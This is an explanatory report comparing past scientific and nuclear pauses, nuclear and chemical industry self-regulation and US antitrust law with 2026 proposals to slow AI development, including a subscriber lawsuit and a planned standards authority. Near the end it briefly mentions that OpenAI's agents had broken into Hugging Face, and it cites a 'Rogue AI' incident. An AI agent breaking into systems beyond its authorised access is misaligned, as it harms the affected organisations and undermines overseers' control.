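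The speech may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Office of the Historian's *328. Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev told the American negotiator it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, but he said so on 26 July, the day after the negotiators had initialled the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which the treaty would isolate. Kennedy also gave up little by making his pledge, because his forces had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could still test underground, so the pledge was weak evidence of good faith by Kydd's standard.

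Western governments had offered similar limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviets had refused each time. The Soviets accepted one in 1963, though inspection technology had not changed. Both sides gave up the comprehensive ban they had said they wanted, so they no longer had to settle their dispute over inspections.

The three governments have mostly complied with the treaty. They stopped testing in the atmosphere, which benefited public health. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have breached the treaty, but a briefing by the National Security Archive (2013) reports that the two superpowers avoided criticizing each other publicly. France and China never signed, and together carried out more than 70 further tests in the atmosphere.

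But the treaty did not slow the arms race. Underground testing became routine, and the American military chiefs supported the treaty only on conditions that included continued testing. In AI terms, the treaty worked as a safety standard, not as an agreement on pace, because it protected people from fallout while both sides went on developing weapons.

### Why some of the pauses held

The table compares the cases, with the moratorium and the treaty as separate agreements.

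| | Parties | Cost of restraint | Ease of spotting a breach | Shared authority | Hostility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Several laboratories in four countries | Possible loss of credit and funding | Easy, since a breach meant publishing | None with power over all of them | Low | Failed |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories worldwide | Some experiments, for seven months | Hard in the laboratory, easier on publication | Funders and journals | Low | Held |
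| Bird flu | 40 researchers and their teams | Follow-up experiments, for a year | Hard in the laboratory, easier on publication | Funders and governments | Low | Held |
| Test moratorium | Three governments | New weapons | Hard for small underground tests | None | High | Collapsed after nearly three years |
| 1963 treaty | Three governments at first | Small, because underground tests continued | Easy | None | High | Held, but others kept testing |

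The rivals that reached agreement were not always friendlier than those that didn't. The friendliest rivals failed to agree in 1939, while two governments that had nearly gone to war in 1962 signed a lasting treaty the next year. Hostility probably did make inspection harder to negotiate and help end the moratorium.

The number of parties doesn't explain the results either. Three governments could not sustain their moratorium, while many laboratories observed the one on recombinant DNA. The number of parties may matter less when a few respected leaders commit first, or when funders and editors can discipline the rest.

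How much the parties had to give up fits the results better. All three agreements that held required only limited sacrifices. The biologists gave up certain experiments for a time, and the superpowers gave up one way of testing but not the tests themselves. The moratorium required the superpowers to stop improving their warheads for as long as it lasted, which was harder to sustain as relations worsened. The fission pact is harder to explain this way, because it required only a delay in publication, but Joliot expected to lose a great deal if others published first.

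Easy checking did not produce an agreement in 1939, but the superpowers failed to reach a comprehensive test ban because they did not agree on underground inspections. McDonnell similarly concludes from three cases of nuclear diplomacy that great powers cooperate more easily when they don't expect either side to gain an advantage, when they think about the long term and when cheating is hard to hide. The first condition fits the moratorium poorly, and McDonnell himself finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed a halt that would have preserved America's lead.

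### Whether famous successes mislead

A list of well-known pauses will make agreement look more common than it is, because people remember Asilomar and the 1963 treaty for their success. Many other attempts may have failed so early that few people heard of them. Szilard had already proposed secrecy to British physicists in 1935, but they responded coolly, and the attempt left little for historians to study.

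Agreements also tend to survive if they require little, and, as Fearon warned, rivals who expect cheating may never negotiate seriously. The record will therefore contain mostly easy cases. The 1963 treaty is a good example, since negotiators removed the difficult part before signing.

Including failures reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. McDonnell began with all the significant American attempts at nuclear cooperation with a great-power rival that he could identify, then chose one success, one failure and one that began well and ended badly. Those three cases can be used to compare outcomes, but not to estimate how often such efforts succeed. Five agreements are too few to show which of five features mattered most, especially when low cost and a shared funder often occur together.

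Comparing the same rivals at different times is more informative. American physicists could not keep a secret in 1939 but kept one in 1940, when there was a war and a committee that worked through the journals. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a comprehensive nuclear test ban but quickly agreed on a limited one. Even in these cases, several things changed at once. But the comparisons show that rivals who fail to agree once can agree later, and a few successes are enough to refute the claim that hostile or competing groups never can.

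### Where AI differs

AI companies would give up more by pausing than the biologists did in 1974. The biologists' laboratories lost some months of research, while an AI company might lose customers and investors it needs to survive. AI companies can also profit from a model without publishing how it works, by selling access to it or using it internally. Journal editors could in effect enforce secrecy in 1940 and discourage forbidden experiments in 1974, but they have no such power over these companies.

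No single funder supports the competing AI companies. Governments could act as a shared authority within their own borders, as the US government did when it stopped funding some virus experiments, but the American and Chinese governments are rivals themselves.

Dangerous AI work is also harder to separate from other AI work. Berg's group could name a few types of experiment to pause and leave the rest alone, but training a more capable model usually improves its useful and dangerous abilities together. Amodei thought a ban on a few dangerous uses was the most feasible option. Such a ban would most resemble the 1974 moratorium, but it would not limit the pace of development.

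The 1963 test ban treaty let countries keep testing nuclear weapons underground. A rough counterpart in AI would be an agreement that restricted releasing models but not using them inside the company. It would be easier to check than an agreement that also covered internal use, and it might hold for years, but companies could continue internal development at full speed.

The superpowers could also accept a treaty without France and China, because both were far behind them in nuclear weapons. AI companies that slow down together may have less time before an outsider catches up, especially if it can copy their methods. But only a handful of companies lead the field, and several of their heads have said publicly that they want a slower pace. Their position is closer to Cohen and Boyer's in 1974 than to Szilard's in 1939, though a company head who paused would risk investors' money as well as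 a place in the history of science.

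## Safety bodies run by competitors, and the law on their agreements

AI companies have no shared funder or journal editor to discipline them, so some plan to create a safety body of their own. After disasters in other industries, American nuclear utilities set up an inspectorate that could embarrass a chief executive, and chemical companies adopted a code that they could ignore. Competition law usually lets competitors write safety standards together but may forbid them to agree on how fast to develop their products.

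### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the utilities that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), an account of INPO by the regulation scholar Joseph Rees, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Federal law also gave them a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered, the owner of every other reactor had to pay a share, up to $5 million per reactor from 1975 and $63 million from 1988.

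INPO inspects each plant every year or two. A team that includes engineers and managers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks watching people work and comparing the plant with the best in the industry, which is a higher standard than the law requires. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but presents them at a private annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so each of them learns whose plants are doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with good ratings.

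Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate and that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's two top executives left within months. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, because a utility that ignored its peers could expect the regulator to step in.

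The typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. There were no similar American utilities outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. Rees's interviews and case histories show how INPO put pressure on managers, but not how much of the improvement it caused.

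Both INPO and the NRC could still miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten it out over several years, and neither body's inspectors had noticed. INPO's secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge its work. A campaign group sued the NRC for its copies of INPO reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them.

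### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme first developed in Canada. Its codes covered matters such as pollution, accident prevention and how customers handled chemicals, and every member had to promise to follow them. But companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside inspection at first. By the end of the 1990s it had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

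Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. This let them compare companies in the programme with chemical companies outside it.

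Companies were more likely to take part if they were large, had well-known names or polluted more than expected. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. This doesn't prove that membership made anyone worse, because companies that find it hard to cut pollution may also be the ones that join. But it does give outsiders good reason to doubt that membership was a sign of a cleaner company.

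An example shows why poor performers might want to join such a code. Suppose a careful company already does everything the code requires, and membership brings it goodwill worth 3. A careless company faces more suspicion, so membership is worth 5 to it, but obeying the code would cost it 6. If nobody checks, the careless company joins, ignores the code and gains 5, more than the careful one. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and that an expelled company loses the 5 and a further 4 from bad publicity. Cheating is then worth 5 − 9*q* on average, so the careless company stays out once *q* exceeds about 56%.

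If too many careless companies join, customers eventually learn that membership means little, and the careful companies lose the goodwill they hoped for. In a 2003 study, Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for this pattern in four trade associations' programmes. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies, but the forest industry's programme, which had expelled members for failing to comply, did not. With only four programmes to compare, other differences between the industries could explain the result.

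Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found more mixed results. In one from 2013, they tried to account for differences between companies that joined Responsible Care and those that did not, and estimated that the program raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16%. In another, they estimated that it cut the yearly chance of an accident at those plants by about 69%. An accident harms the company's own workers and equipment, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on others. A code without sanctions may therefore work better for dangers that a company already has reason to avoid.

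### Why the law treats pace and standards differently

American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output. If a court decided that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict output, even a compelling safety argument would probably not justify the agreement. The Supreme Court rejected such an argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to unsafe buildings. An agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company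 still setting its own development schedule, would be much easier to defend.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces air pollution from cars. The companies shared their patents and had agreed to announce new devices jointly. The government said they also agreed on when to install the devices, and that in the early 1960s they decided not to fit exhaust controls in California before the 1967 model year. In 1964 California approved four devices made by other companies, which meant the law would require controls on 1966 cars, and the carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date.

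The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting they had broken the law. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their sharing of technical secrets. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether joint research had slowed the development of pollution controls or, as the industry claimed, helped it.

The stated aim of an agreement between AI companies would be the opposite, to delay a danger instead of a safeguard. But competitors can describe either kind of delay as responsible cooperation, and companies that agree to slow down might save money by doing less of the research their customers would have wanted. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives another reason for suspicion, because trust between firms may allow them to take turns developing dangerous technology.

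Courts usually treat safety standards more leniently. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, they apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards bodies. The act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Companies can also break antitrust law by using standards to shut out rivals. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipe. In 1988, the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

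The difficult cases are agreements that fall between a safety standard and a limit on the pace of development. In his earlier paper, Felstead assessed the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Pauses that each company chooses for itself carry little legal risk because there is no agreement, while a contract to pause together carries considerable risk. If all developers hire the same auditor and promise to pause when any model fails, they could argue for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. A pause required by law doesn't break antitrust law.

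The same reasoning applies to what Holland & Knight call capability checkpoints. Companies might agree, for example, that a model able to break into software on its own must pass certain tests before its developer continues. Such a rule looks like a safety standard if only that developer has to stop, but more like a restriction of output if every developer does. Stopping everyone, however, protects the first company to reach the checkpoint from being overtaken.

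Even OpenAI's old promise to step aside for a safer rival could cause legal trouble. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead notes that it also promised to start assisting the rival. The rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI stopped competing.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower development, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in northern California, although the companies had not signed an agreement. The four, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, argue that the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

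The subscribers object to what their complaint calls replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", not to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They say the agreement began with a statement by AI company employees in July and largely took shape on 12 September, when the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's ideas.

The subscribers will probably have the most difficulty proving that there was an agreement. Felstead explains that companies don't break this part of the law merely by acting alike or reacting to each other. Public approval of an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly since Hassabis said the details needed work. Private messages between the companies could be much stronger evidence, and a lawsuit may uncover any that exist.

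The court has not decided whether there was an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI invoked arbitration and tried to separate itself from the case. The subscribers opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

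### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei wrote in his essay that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government to mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

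Felstead argues for changing the law because companies that fear a lawsuit may avoid even useful cooperation. The law that protects joint research doesn't cover a pause, so Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to temporary, publicly reviewed restrictions on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability in a model. A 2015 law already exempts companies that share information about cyberattacks.

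Officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies could use the rules to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited AI companies to bring him their concerns.

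Others suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley answered it with "no, no, no" at a hearing on 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants to make companies pay for damage done by AI agents they designed recklessly. Altman didn't ask for an exemption first, and said OpenAI could begin work on safety without one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

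Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought government guidance would help, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought regulators lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that accepting safety as a justification could lead them to accept many other social and economic goals. The Chamber, a business lobby group, did not name the experts or say how many there were.

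Mondaq notes that guidance describes only how the agencies will use their own powers. A court may find it persuasive, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, as the subscribers have already done. The government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks also covered technical warnings rather than output or release dates, so an updated version might not cover an agreement on the pace of development.

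Lawsuits can change what a company should do even if it trusts its rivals. In the assurance game, mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, so a company would refuse to join a slowdown if it expected to lose more than 1 in court. Private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If customers lost 0.4 per company and were certain to win their case, each company would pay 1.2, which would reduce the value of restraint to 2.8 and make racing the better choice. Felstead's proposed extension would change this result, because the research law limits damages to the actual loss. Each company would then pay 0.4, and restraint would still be worth 3.6.

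Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to agree on. They can probably share test methods, report incidents to one another and write safety standards under existing law. A joint limit on the pace of development carries much more legal risk. Congress could exempt companies that agree to one. It could instead set the limit itself, which would remove the antitrust problem and prevent companies from withdrawing at will.

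### From the July letter to the December deadlines

The companies' public effort to coordinate in 2026 began with their staff. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, Huamani reports. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted a change that applied to every company, and did not ask their own employers to slow down first.

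Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. The first was to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Holland & Knight say such limits might cover the computing power used in training, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The third was a wider agreement that included authoritarian governments, with inspections to check compliance.

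Altman, Musk and Hassabis welcomed the proposal within hours, but Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the predictions of disaster irresponsible; Nvidia sells chips that would be less urgent to buy if AI development slowed.

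On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The idea came from Hassabis's July plan and was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

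The companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. A Chinese summary of the same report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

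The planned authority would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and work out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises. 李 reports that the planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the US government's testing centre. They expected Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models to be outside the first round of assessments.

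The names under discussion suggest that independent experts may be hard to find. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, which already evaluates both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people on the list had not yet been approached, so it is weak evidence of who will eventually run the authority.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord. The signatories included two of the companies that had resisted new oversight. The administration called the accord "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

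In November, ten AI companies and six governments signed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Cohere also signed, two months after Gomez complained about a cartel, which fits his claim that the dispute was over who writes the rules, not whether AI needs any.

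Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for parts of it. CNA (2026) reports the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it would stop models getting into systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

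The table separates what people announced openly from what is known only through unnamed sources, and from what had happened by 3 December.

| Plan | Announced openly | Known from unnamed sources | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access in September | Little | Both signed agreements with evaluators |
| Joint limits on pace | Amodei proposed them, and three rivals gave general support | Companies' requests for legal protection | No limit announced |
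| Standards authority | OpenAI confirmed joint work with Anthropic and Google | Its name, tasks, candidates and launch date | Planning |
| White House accord | Six companies signed, and the White House published deadlines | Little | A meeting on progress, with the first deadlines still to come |
| Paris call | Ten companies and six governments signed | Little | Signing only |

### Whether the new bodies could work

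The planned authority has the right tasks but may lack the power to carry them out. Stan reports that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. FINRA, its model, can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI authority without those features would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

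| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Planned AI authority, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO's staff and people from other utilities | Mostly the companies themselves | Auditors it certifies, with its own testing undecided | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| Result of failure | Pressure from other chief executives and higher insurance premiums | No expulsions | Not set out | No legal penalty |
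| Regulator that can step in | One that can close a plant | One for pollution law, but not for the code | None planned | None with power to enforce the accord |
| Members | Every utility with a reactor | Members of the trade association | Three founders, with others to be decided | Six companies |

The founders may be more careful than the companies that Responsible Care attracted, since they asked for standards before any law required them to. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also famous and heavily criticized, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. Companies in that position gain a lot from belonging to a safety body, whether or not it changes what they do. Outsiders could learn more from whether the authority ever publishes a finding that embarrasses a founder than from the founders' membership.

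AI companies would find INPO's methods hard to copy because nuclear utilities rarely competed for customers. A manager could open a plant to engineers from another utility without losing business to it. An AI company that let in a competitor's engineers might reveal its next product to them, so independent evaluators would have to do the inspections. Reading out a private ranking to rival chief executives could still put pressure on a careless company, but a competitor could leak a bad result to its customers or investors.

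Nuclear safety also paid for itself more directly than AI safety does. A plant with fewer unexpected shutdowns sells more electricity. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. INPO never had to persuade its members to produce less. Some safety work is profitable for AI companies too, because customers dislike systems that misbehave, and an industry body might do well at promoting that work. But a company usually expects to lose money by delaying its next model. INPO's record therefore gives more hope for common safety standards than for a common limit on pace.

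Governments could fill some of the gaps in these plans. The accord already requires auditors, and Illinois's law requires yearly outside reviews, so a state or federal regulator could require companies to use an auditor certified by the authority, and could act on the auditor's findings. If Congress passed a liability law like Hawley's, AI companies would have more reason to buy insurance, and insurers could charge less to companies that passed a strict inspection. A careless company would then pay higher premiums each year, even if its rivals did not want to confront it.
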